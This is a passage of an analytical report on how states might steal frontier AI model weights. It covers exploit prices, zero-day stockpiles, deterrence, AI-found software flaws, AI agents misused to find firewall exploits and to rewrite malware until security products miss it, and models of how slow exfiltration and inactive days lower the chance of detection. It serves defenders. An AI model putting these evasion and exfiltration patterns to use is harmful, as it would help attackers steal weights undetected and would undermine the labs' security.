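Those costs are small compared with the cost of building a frontier model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5bn on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500m on the final training runs of the models it released. Crowdfense's top price is 0.2% of that total and 2% of the amount spent on final training runs. Spending has grown since. Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's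 *The finances of AI*, though that figure covers more than training.

The comparison is rough because most of the listed prices are for phone exploits, while an attack on a lab might need flaws in firewalls or cloud software, plus a team to run the operation for months. Development cost is also a poor measure of what a thief gains, since a rival that learns what worked can reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Still, exploits would have to become perhaps a hundred times more expensive before their price alone deterred a state that wanted the model.

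### Whether frontier weights are always worth it

The escalation view is right only if the stakes exceed T whenever a frontier model is the target. In the earlier invented example, the leading state values the weights at $10bn and has an even chance of success, so its stakes are $5bn. With w = 0.9, P = 0.9 and S = 0.5, using an exploit costs the state 36% of the exploit's value. The state would hold back only if the exploit were worth more than $13.9bn, which is hard to believe of something it could replace for $9m. The middling programme, with stakes of $50m, would hold back if its exploit were worth more than $139m.

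But the state may not be able to replace the exploit in time. DeSombre Bernsen warns that a government that buys a capability has no guarantee of finding a similar one later. Suppose the state sees a 5% chance of a war next year in which this exploit would be worth $20bn. If using it now lowers its chance of surviving until then by 40 percentage points, the expected loss is $400m. That is enough to restrain the middling programme but not the leading state. DeSombre Bernsen finds that China's domestic supply is much larger than that of the United States, so replacing an exploit may be harder for American buyers than for Chinese ones.

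States have a limited supply of skilled people as well as exploits. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run only a handful of top-priority operations a year, so a state has to weigh an AI lab against every other target when it decides where to assign those people.

Substitutes also reduce the stakes, as distillation did for the middling programme. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship models' capability at a sixth of the cost. If a substitute also gave the leading state 90% of the value, the theft would add only $1bn and the stakes would fall to $500m, only $100m more than the $400m the state expects to lose by risking its exploit.

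A state may keep its exploit in reserve if the stolen model would give it only a short lead. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If the state expects competitors to catch up with the stolen model in half the time it first assumed, and this halves the value of the theft, the stakes drop to $250m and the state keeps its exploit.

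Together, these considerations can restrain the leading state, though none of them does so alone. They are weakest when a model can do something no other model can, such as break a particular cipher, or when a lab keeps the model to itself.

Urgency, by contrast, gives a state a reason to act sooner. A state that expects a crisis next spring can't wait for a better model in the autumn. Hardening can also create urgency if the state knows about it in advance. Anthropic aims to finish most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. If those improvements will close a path that a state holds, the state's capability has a low P, as in the third row of the first table, and the state has a reason to use it before the deadline. A lab that announces dates should expect some attackers to plan around them, and should install detection before it begins the slower work.

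So it isn't true as a general rule that closing easier attack paths pushes states to use held-back capabilities against frontier models. It is plausible when a leading state wants a model that has no close substitutes, which is the theft labs fear most.

### Deterrence by denial

Political scientists have argued about the same decision from the defender's side. Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), defines deterrence as making someone believe that an act will bring them more harm than the benefit they expect. He lists four means: the threat of punishment, denial by defence, economic ties that make an attack harmful to the attacker, and norms.

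Denial works by making an attack look futile or by "chewing up the attacker's resources and time". Its large advantage over punishment is that the defender doesn't need to know who the attacker is. Nye thinks good defences can eliminate most attacks by unsophisticated users, and that removing the easy targets helps deter non-state groups and weak states. But he expects at least some operations by a major power's military or intelligence agencies to get through most defences. He thinks better ordinary security still helps against those agencies because it frees the government to concentrate on them.

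Nye also describes a punishment that requires no attribution. The victim publishes the attacker's code, software makers fix the flaws, and the attacker loses an expensive exploit everywhere. A lab can do this without a government's help by reporting what it finds to the software's maker. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, reporting lowers S. Governments can also disrupt attackers' servers or publish their malicious code, as US Cyber Command has done with Russian malware.

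Critics doubt that deterrence suits cyberspace. Lonergan (2022) describes Michael Fischerkeller's argument that rivals there are in constant contact, which creates insurmountable obstacles to deterrence. He thinks states should instead operate continuously against each other and arrive at shared limits through practice. His argument is persuasive for routine hacking, since a lab can't expect a foreign service to stop probing its network. But using a rare exploit is a separate decision with its own downside, and a state can probe for years without making it. Constant contact may even help the lab if it catches some of the probes and learns from them.

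The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* raises a different objection, arguing that states need to face greater accountability for what they do in cyberspace. Labs can't impose sanctions or expel diplomats, so this is advice for governments. It also depends on someone discovering the theft and tracing it. Nye has since argued for combining his four means, writing in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* that none is perfect on its own.

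Both deterrence and the threshold model depend on who makes the decision. Nye points out that different parts of a government, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry, see the same risks differently. A hacking unit that gets credit for stealing model weights may care little about the diplomatic damage or about using up an exploit that another agency was saving. The state would then act when the stakes are too low to justify it given the state's own interests.

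### Deterring an attempt and delaying it

A state that leaves its exploit unused this year may still use it later. In the first case of the worked example, stakes high enough for the state to act come up every 1.6 years on average, or every 1.9 years with better detection. The chance that the state uses the exploit before someone else finds and fixes the flaw falls only from 94% to 92%, so better detection does little to prevent the first use. It has a larger effect on later uses. The state can expect about 1.1 uses in total over the exploit's life instead of 1.8, and much of that benefit goes to later targets.

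The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Stuxnet was meant only to delay Iran's nuclear program, and Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it did so by about six months. They note that such a delay is worth much more before a country has nuclear weapons than after. If a lab delays the theft of a model by a year, the thief gets a model that has lost most of its commercial lead. The delay also gives others time to prepare for what the model can do. If the model can break a common form of encryption, a year is long enough to replace some of the vulnerable systems, although messages that a state has already recorded will stay exposed.

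Shorter delays help if the lab uses them to respond. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) models a defence that holds for a limited time, while the defender needs time to detect the attack and react. If copying the weights would take ten days, a lab that needs six days to notice and two to cut the connection stops the thief before the copy is complete. If the lab needs nine days to notice, the thief finishes a day before the connection is cut. In the model, the defender can then take back control of what it lost, but a lab can't take back a copy of its weights.

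Delay can also help the state, because next year's model may be worth more to it. Suppose the weights become 50% more valuable to the state over the year. If the lab halves the chance of theft in that time, the expected value of the theft to the state falls by a quarter, but if the lab only cuts the chance from 50% to 40%, it rises by a fifth.

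## How fast a stock of secret software flaws drains and refills

When a lab exposes one of a state's zero-days, the state's loss depends on how soon it can replace it. If a replacement takes a week, the state loses little more than the purchase price, but if it takes three years, the state may have to give up other operations that needed the same exploit.

### The balance of gains and losses

A state adds to its stock of zero-days by finding flaws itself and by buying exploits from companies and brokers. It loses exploits when it gets caught using them, and it also loses some that it has never used. Another researcher may find the same flaw and report it, or programmers may rewrite part of a program and remove the flaw without knowing it was there.

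Suppose a state adds r exploits a year, burns u of them through use and loses a share m of its stock for other reasons. The stock, N, stops growing or shrinking when r = u + mN, so its size is

N = (r − u) / m

A state that adds 12 exploits a year and uses up 2 will eventually have a stock of 50 if unused exploits last five years on average (m = 0.2), but only 10 if they last one year (m = 1).

A state can use less of its stock against one lab than the total suggests. An exploit for iPhones doesn't open a firewall, and an attack may need several exploits in a row. If it needs three, and each has a 90% chance of still working at the end of the year, the chance that all three still work is 73%.

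### Exploit lifetimes before AI

Outsiders rarely see a real stock of secret flaws, but *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, analyzes a private research group's data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Over one year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit.

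An average life of 6.9 years implies that a stock loses roughly 14% of its exploits a year, if the risk of losing each one is constant. That is higher than the 5.7% rediscovery rate, but RAND calculated the two figures differently. The 5.7% is also a minimum, because RAND couldn't count flaws that a second group found and also kept secret.

All the data came from one group, which chose its own targets and may have been better or worse at hiding its work than an intelligence service. The 22-day figure covers writing the exploit but not finding the flaw, which may take longer. The records also end years before AI models could search for flaws.

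By those figures, a state that burned a typical exploit in 2017 lost years of future use. Writing a replacement took only weeks, but the state first had to find another flaw of the same kind.

### American and Chinese suppliers

Governments increasingly buy exploits because their own agencies can't find enough of them. According to DeSombre Bernsen, commercial vendors with government customers accounted for about half of the zero-days that Google found attackers using in 2023 and 2024. Her comparison of the two largest buyers suggests that they would replace lost exploits at different speeds.

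| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where exploits come from | Relies on foreign talent; sparse investment at home, mostly in defence | A much larger domestic supply, plus growing recruitment in East Asia and the Middle East |
| How the state buys | Through large contractors and middlemen, who raise the price | Through many separate contracts with short cycles |
| What it does with them | Pays for very accurate and stealthy exploits | Outsources operations and goes on using exploits after the flaws become public |

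American suppliers also go through "feast-or-famine" contract cycles, which must make it harder to keep a steady team of researchers.

China also gets more value from "n-days", flaws that are already public but that many organisations haven't yet patched. A Chinese service that loses a firewall zero-day at an AI lab can still use it for months against a ministry or university that is slower to patch. So reporting the flaw protects the lab and everyone else who updates quickly, but the service loses less than it would if the exploit stopped working everywhere.

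In a comparison finished in 2025, DeSombre Bernsen found that China's offensive cyber industry was already closely tied to its AI institutions and that private companies there were using AI in cyber operations.

### What defenders have found and fixed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. If defenders find and fix flaws that intelligence services hold, the services' stocks shrink even if no one catches an attack.

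Many flaws have been found, but far fewer have been fixed. The first row below comes from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026). The second is a count by the security company VulnCheck in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the third comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

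| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Found | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early November | All findings in Anthropic's public ledger | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| 30 November | Flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The rows count different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A finding in the ledger may still be waiting for someone to check or report it, and the ledger includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic has withdrawn. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's numbers and concluded that the criticism is partly valid and partly based on a misreading. But on any of these counts, most of the flaws remain unfixed. VulnCheck found that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since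 September.

Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme. Cornelißen notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. State hackers favour network equipment, which companies like Cisco make, so the programme may be draining the hackers' stocks most in products where outsiders can't count the fixes. Microsoft, which has a similar effort, told customers in July to expect more fixes in each Windows release as AI finds more flaws, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*.

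Many findings would not help a thief. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security reviews. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) admits writing the faulty code in 1998. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine, but not to copy files. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. One project is too small a sample to judge the scanner's accuracy, but volunteers have to spend time on every mistaken report.

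The delay in fixing is partly deliberate. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to move to a 30-day period for the most serious flaws, starting in January 2027. Shorter deadlines put pressure on software makers but also give attackers the details sooner, when many users may still be unprotected.

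The unpublished findings are worth stealing. In early November, 7,349 of the findings in the ledger were public, and Anthropic and the affected projects were keeping the details of about 30,600 others private. Even if only 1% of those led to useful exploits, a thief who copied the details would gain about 300. A lab that helps drain states' stocks therefore needs to protect its list of flaws as well as its model weights.

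### How much Mythos changed

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

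RAND's figure of 22 days covers turning a flaw into a working exploit, the step that Mythos clearly improved. An attacker can speed up that step for known flaws as well as secret ones, so Epoch AI's result doesn't show that the supply of zero-days has grown. A lead of seven months is also short. If the earlier trend continued, other leading models would have caught up with the April version of Mythos around November. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which it says finds flaws better than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

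Provos found the 27-year-old flaw again with three less advanced models, including GLM 5.1, whose weights anyone can download. This is weaker evidence than a first discovery, since Provos already knew the flaw was there. But GLM 5.1 also searched a widely used software library without human guidance. Provos puts the cost of checking a piece of software at tens to a few hundred dollars, and advises defenders to assume that attackers can do the same.

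### What attackers have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the best public evidence that attackers can use AI to refill a stock of secret flaws. It describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that included two computer science undergraduates. The group had Claude search the software of firewalls and similar network devices around the clock. Claude examined the code, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies of the products.

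One such workflow produced more than a dozen findings in a month that Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days, though some may have been harmless or already known. The evidence is firmer for a second project, in which the group found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its lab. The group also tried to exploit network devices belonging to several governments, but Anthropic doesn't say that any attempt worked.

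This case therefore concerns zero-days. If only a quarter of the month's dozen were real and the pace continued, the workflow would produce about 36 a year, though a month is too short to establish a pace. Google's team counted 90 zero-days in use across all known attackers in 2025. Undergraduates using ordinary commercial models could apparently do work that states used to buy from specialists.

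Anthropic at least interrupted the group's work by banning its accounts, but no one can ban a group from using a downloaded copy of GLM 5.1.

Attackers normally have to rebuild their malware once security products recognise it. The same report describes a Russian group, which Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, that used AI agents to do this work. The agents watched for detections and rewrote the malware until nothing recognised it. This doesn't require a new zero-day, but it means a lab that exposes an attacker's malware can no longer expect to delay the attacker much.

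Martin reports that, as of mid-September, reported vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but observers had not seen a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. Attackers may be holding flaws back, or they may lack the people to use them. Investigators may also be missing some attacks.

### The December breaches

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials blamed hackers tied to China for several recent breaches of government networks, including systems that the CIA and FBI use (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The hackers used Artex, a tool that directs AI agents through the steps of a break-in. The officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but it wasn't clear how serious the breaches were. China routinely denies such accusations (AsiaOne, 2026, *China-linked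 hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*).

Artex typically tries large numbers of exploits for known, unpatched flaws. Nobody has said publicly which flaws the hackers used in these breaches, so a zero-day remains possible. But the reports are evidence of faster attacks, not of a larger stock of secret flaws. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says such tools haven't invented new types of flaws. That doesn't rule out zero-days, since an unknown flaw can be of a familiar type.

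A similar campaign also seems to have relied on known flaws. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agent picked targets and looked for exploit tools. That search suggests that someone else had already written the tools.

If the hackers got into CIA and FBI systems through known flaws, they didn't need their reserve of secret flaws even against agencies that should be among the best defended. An AI lab that patches slowly would be just as easy for them to break into. A patch that takes a month to install is of little use against intrusions with Artex, which the FBI has seen go from the choice of a target to high-level access in under three hours, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

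The tool's speed makes it easier to detect, though. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the bureau's alert, which describes the tool's traffic as noisy enough to set off alarms, although defenders have little time to respond. A state that wants to copy a lab's weights unnoticed would have reason to choose a quieter method, possibly a zero-day.

### How long the loss lasts

Suppose a lab burns an exploit that would otherwise have lasted another L years on average, and the state needs an average of R years to find a replacement. The state is one exploit short until the replacement arrives or until the old exploit would have died anyway, whichever comes first. If both events happen at constant rates, the average shortage lasts

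RL / (R + L)

years. The table uses RAND's 6.9 years where exploits last as long as they used to, and the other figures are invented.

| Situation | Exploit would have lasted | Replacement takes | Average shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6.9 years | 1 year | 10 months |
| AI helps only attackers | 6.9 years | 1 month | 1 month |
| AI shortens exploits' lives but not the search for new ones | 6 months | 1 year | 4 months |
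| AI does both | 6 months | 1 month | 26 days |
| Useful flaws become scarce | 2 years | 3 years | 14 months |

The shortage ends sooner when attackers find flaws faster. It also ends sooner when defenders find them faster, because the state loses less when it uses up an exploit that would soon have stopped working.

A state has to pay more to keep its stock full if its exploits stop working sooner. To maintain 20 exploits that last 6.9 years, it needs about three replacements a year. If they last six months, it needs 40. At $1m each, the annual cost rises from about $3m to $40m. That could be too much for a middling programme that values a lab's weights at $100m, but a leading state could easily pay it. If AI cut the price of an exploit to $100,000, the annual cost would fall to $4m.

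Fixing flaws sets a state back for longest when useful flaws are scarce. Suppose a skilled attacker could find 1,000 flaws in a firewall, and a state has exploits for 20 of them. If defenders fix 50 flaws at random, the state can expect to lose one exploit and can easily find another. If there were only 100 flaws, the state could expect to lose ten exploits to the same 50 fixes, and only half the flaws would remain. Defenders will probably fix more of the flaws the state exploits than they would by chance if both sides search with similar AI models, since the models should tend to find the same flaws.

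The Glasswing counts suggest that flaws are still plentiful, because the models keep finding thousands more. Fixing them is slower, and Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that experts see it as the main bottleneck. Rescorla (2026), in a July draft of *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. For now, a lab should expect a leading state to replace a burned exploit fairly quickly, particularly if it was for a common type of network device.

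Secret flaws may become scarce sooner in a small system than in the software market as a whole. A lab can limit the machines that hold its weights to a few programs, search those thoroughly with its own best models and install the fixes the same day. It can do this even though it can't remove every flaw from Windows, and it doesn't have to wait for volunteers to patch 680 projects. Anthropic has reportedly fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that total is little guide to how many a state could have used.

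Some controls also remain useful when attackers have plenty of exploits. Provos recommends asking what an attacker can do after finding any flaw. In December 2021, attackers around the world exploited a flaw in log4j, common software that records what a program does. In the attacks that mattered, Provos writes, the hacked machine had to fetch more malicious code from outside. A machine that couldn't make outside connections was much safer even without the patch. A lab's limit on outgoing data offers the same kind of protection, even against a state that has a new firewall exploit every month.

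### Insiders and close-access teams

Patching software doesn't affect the rest of a state's reserve, such as recruited engineers or ways to physically enter a data centre. A state loses an insider who quits, changes jobs or gets caught, and recruiting another may take years, even if AI can find new zero-days in a month.

If AI keeps zero-days plentiful, a state has less reason to risk an agent's arrest by using insiders or close-access teams. Those methods become more attractive if defenders manage to make zero-days scarce, so a lab that sees its software getting much harder to break into should strengthen its checks on staff and visitors at the same time.

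## The chance of being caught on a harder path

Hardening could help even against a state that escalates, if the harder path makes the state easier to catch. A lab that notices the operation in time can stop it, and if the lab notices late, the state may still lose an agent or an exploit. A higher risk of discovery also makes a state less willing to use a held-back capability at all. But some harder paths are also harder to detect than the easy ones they replace.

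### Reasons to expect more exposure, and less

A harder path usually has more steps, and the attacker can slip up at each one. If every step has a 5% chance of giving the attacker away, the total chance is 14% over three steps and 40% over ten. The operation may also need more people, any of whom can talk or make a mistake. And it may involve unfamiliar systems, such as the specialised ones that hold model weights, where the attackers don't know what normal activity looks like.

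Closing the easy paths also leaves an intruder with less everyday activity to hide among. Suppose a lab gets 1,000 alerts a week, mostly from people trying stolen passwords, and its staff can investigate 50. If one alert comes from a state and the staff choose at random, they have a 5% chance of picking it. If hardening cuts the total to 100, the chance rises to 50%. Real staff don't choose at random, so the gain would be smaller, and there is no gain if the state never sets off an alert.

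States often hold a capability back because it is hard to detect. An insider with permission to open a file sets off no alarm by opening it. A zero-day in a firewall or router can give a state an unmonitored foothold, because such devices rarely run security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, adds that intruders on these devices can read passwords as they cross the network, so they may never need to touch a monitored computer. This advantage is smaller for a thief of model weights, who has to access the storage where the files are kept to copy them.

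Some easy paths are harder to notice than others. Artex, the automated break-in tool, is easy to notice, but Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) finds that intruders who stay hidden for more than a year often rely on legitimate passwords rather than special malware. A state probably becomes harder to notice if it switches from Artex to a firewall zero-day, but easier to notice if it switches from a stolen password to a van outside the building.

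### The car park in The Hague

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence (MIVD) broke up an operation by Russian military intelligence (GRU) against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Four GRU officers had parked a hired car at the hotel next door, with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot and an antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was already running when the Dutch stepped in, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018).

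The case is one of the clearest public examples of escalation. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that the GRU sent travelling teams when remote hacking failed to capture passwords, or when the captured accounts didn't give enough access. In *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), a blogger thinks the same thing probably happened at the OPCW.

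Escalation did expose the officers, though the OPCW's own network defences contributed little. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* reports that Dutch intelligence was watching the team as it scouted the area. By sending its officers to the Netherlands, the GRU had put them within reach of a defender outside the OPCW. A lab in California would get the same help only if American counter-intelligence officers happened to be watching the right people.

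Being caught did the GRU less harm than one might expect. The Dutch put the four men, who held diplomatic passports, on a plane to Moscow without arresting them. The men had to leave their equipment behind, and it showed the intelligence agencies in detail how they worked, according to Computer Weekly. The Dutch government then publicly identified them to make it harder for them to operate abroad, and the United States brought charges. But within about a month the GRU was sending phishing emails to the OPCW.

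The officers had also been careless. They carried a laptop that still listed the Wi-Fi networks it had joined on earlier trips, and other evidence that led back to GRU headquarters. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* takes this as a sign that the agency thought such trips carried little risk. The agency had reason to think so. According to American prosecutors, two of the same men had already stolen passwords from sports officials in Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne in 2016.

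The GRU's hackers later found a way to attack without travelling to the target. TechSpot describes their 2022 attack through a neighbour's Wi-Fi in Washington as an evolution of the method that failed in The Hague. A state whose team is caught can look for a version of the same attack that avoids the exposure, so the extra risk of a close-access operation may not last.

### An unfamiliar phone at FireEye

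FireEye, an American security company, uncovered a much larger operation in 2020. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that the discovery began with an alert in late November. Someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

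More than 100 employees then investigated. After following every other lead, they took apart FireEye's copy of Orion, a program from the company SolarWinds that organisations use to manage their networks. An official update contained hidden code that let outsiders in.

By then the operation had been running for about fourteen months. SolarWinds dates the first suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019. In October the hackers tested whether they could slip harmless changes into the product. They began inserting the malicious code on 20 February 2020 and removed it from SolarWinds' systems in June without anyone noticing. The intruders had spent "several months" in FireEye's network, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*.

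Mandia told a Senate hearing in February 2021 that about 17,000 companies had installed the malicious update (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2022). The hackers then stole from a far smaller group, about 100 organisations by the government's estimate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency. Microsoft estimated that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the attack.

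Extra staff make an attacker more likely to be caught mainly when they have to work where the other side can see them. A thousand people are hard to keep quiet, yet none of them is known to have given the operation away. They presumably worked in Russia, where no hostile service could easily watch them, while the four men in a Dutch car park were easier to catch.

FireEye also missed the sophisticated part of the attack, the update that let the hackers in. It detected them later, when they tried to log in as an employee and had to deal with the second login check. That check, a defence against stolen passwords, produced the alert that exposed one of the most capable hacking groups in the world. An attacker who takes a harder path may still run into the controls that closed the easy ones, which is a good argument for closing the easy paths even if some states will escalate.

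It is only one case, though, and FireEye investigates break-ins for a living. A lab can notice something odd and still not find out what it means, as happened earlier at the US Justice Department. According to beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, an extract from a Wired article, the department's investigators suspected a flaw in the SolarWinds software and pointed the company to a particular file. SolarWinds' engineers couldn't find a flaw, and after some weeks the two sides stopped talking. The title of Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* suggests that about six months were lost.

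It is also impossible to tell whether better security pushed the hackers towards SolarWinds. The same group was also breaking into organisations with guessed or leaked passwords, which Mandia called the most common way in other than SolarWinds. It seems to have used easy and difficult paths at the same time.

### How small daily chances add up

An intruder who wants a large file has to stay undetected for as long as the copying takes. If the lab has a chance d of noticing the intruder on any one day, and the copying takes n days, the chance that it notices before the end is

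1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

The term (1 − d)ⁿ is the chance that nobody notices on any of the n days.

RAND says that frontier models run to terabytes and that their size makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and d, the lab's daily chance of noticing the copying, is 0.5%. At 100 gigabytes a day, the copying takes 20 days and the lab has about a 10% chance of noticing. At 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 200 days and the chance rises to about 63%.

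The lab could also raise d, but it would need to reach about 11%, more than twenty times its starting level, to have a 90% chance of catching the faster thief. For the slower thief, 1.1% would be enough. Anything that forces a thief to copy slowly, such as a limit on outgoing data, therefore makes mediocre monitoring much more useful.

Slow copying also reduces the advantage a state gets from entering quietly. Suppose the lab has a 30% chance of noticing a thief who enters by a noisy, easy path, and a 5% chance of noticing one who uses a zero-day. The table shows the chance that the lab notices either the entry or the copying.

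| Way in | Copying takes 20 days | Copying takes 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, easy path | 37% | 74% |
| Quiet zero-day | 14% | 65% |

The zero-day cuts the thief's risk of being caught by more than half if copying is fast, but it makes little difference if copying is slow, because most of the risk then comes after the thief is inside.

The formula assumes the lab has the same, independent chance of noticing the theft each day. This overstates the lab's chance of catching the thief over time, because a lab that can't detect a method on Monday probably can't detect it on Tuesday either. Each row below assumes the lab doesn't know whether its monitoring can detect this thief's method at all, but keeps the average chance of detection on the first day at 0.5%.

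| Chance that the monitoring can detect the method | Daily chance if it can | Noticed within 20 days | Noticed within 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 43% |
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 10% |

In the bottom row, 180 more days hardly raise the chance of being caught. If the monitoring works, it catches the thief fairly soon, and if it doesn't, more time makes no difference.

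The SolarWinds hackers did several things that made their chance of being noticed vary from day to day. Mandia testified that their code stayed inactive for the first 11 days so that nobody would connect its first signals with the update. It also looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. The intruders were in FireEye's network for only a few hours at a time, with about a week between visits. A thief who copied 70 gigabytes on one day a week would also finish in about 200 days. But if the lab could notice the theft only on active days, it would have about 29 chances, and the probability of catching the thief would fall from 63% to about 13%. A strict daily limit on outgoing data would stop the thief from making up for the inactive days.

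Copying more slowly may also lower d. If staff notice a thief only by the amount of data leaving, someone who takes a tenth as much each day might face a tenth of the daily risk. At 0.05% a day for 200 days, the total risk is again about 10%, so the theft takes longer but the thief is no more likely to be caught. Slow copying is riskier only if the lab can notice something besides volume, such as a strange login or a program that shouldn't be running.

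### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, now owned by Google, publishes the best regular figures on detection. In the attacks it investigated in 2025, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, according to its latest annual report. SecurityWeek reports that the median had earlier fallen from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023.

Much of that improvement wouldn't help against a spy. Extortion groups announce themselves when they want money, which ends the count of time undetected, as the figures on who noticed first show.

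| Who first noticed or revealed the break-in | All 2025 cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

A state that has copied a lab's weights is unlikely to tell the lab, so the relevant figures exclude breaches that the attacker disclosed. In the remaining cases, organisations discovered the breach themselves about 60% of the time and learned of it from an outsider about 40% of the time. The share that discovered it themselves was lower in 2024. In the SolarWinds campaign, almost every victim learned of the breach from outsiders. Mandia said that the victims "had no idea" until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

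Espionage cases in Mandiant's data lasted a median of 122 days. The median was the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and are the closest thing in the data to a planted insider. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that attackers install on network equipment, lasted an average of 393 days.

We can use these figures to roughly check the invented 0.5%. If the daily chance of discovery were constant, we could work out d from each figure and use the formula to calculate the chance of catching each thief before the copying was complete.

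| Cases | Implied daily chance | 20-day copy | 200-day copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (median 14 days) | 4.8% | 63% | Over 99% |
| Espionage (median 122 days) | 0.6% | 11% | 68% |
| BRICKSTORM (average 393 days) | 0.25% | 5% | 40% |

The invented figure is close to the rate for ordinary espionage and about double the rate for BRICKSTORM. A frontier lab should catch intruders more often than the average Mandiant client does, at least on the machines that hold its weights, but it should also expect more skilled spies. The difference between the first and last rows is evidence against the exposure argument, since the attackers with the most specialised methods stayed hidden longest.

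### Operations that nobody hears about

All these figures come from break-ins that somebody discovered. Suppose spies carry out 100 break-ins, victims discover 60 of them, and half of those discoveries come within 122 days. The published median would be 122 days, but victims would have discovered only 30 of the 100 break-ins in that time. If victims had discovered only 20 break-ins in total, the median could still be 122 days, with only 10 of the 100 discovered by then. The implied rates in the table are therefore probably too high, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say by how much.

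The Hague case shows how one arrest can change the record. From data on the seized equipment, American investigators confirmed that the GRU had used it at a hotel in Lausanne in 2016 and at another in Kuala Lumpur in 2017. The public already knew that someone had stolen athletes' medical records, because the GRU published them under the name of a fake activist group, but it didn't know about the men with the antenna. If the Dutch had missed the car, the record might contain none of this team's close-access trips, and one might conclude that the GRU didn't make them.

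The handful of known trips are known because this team was caught, and they don't include trips by teams that were never caught. Dividing the one failed trip by the number of known trips therefore doesn't give the risk of capture.

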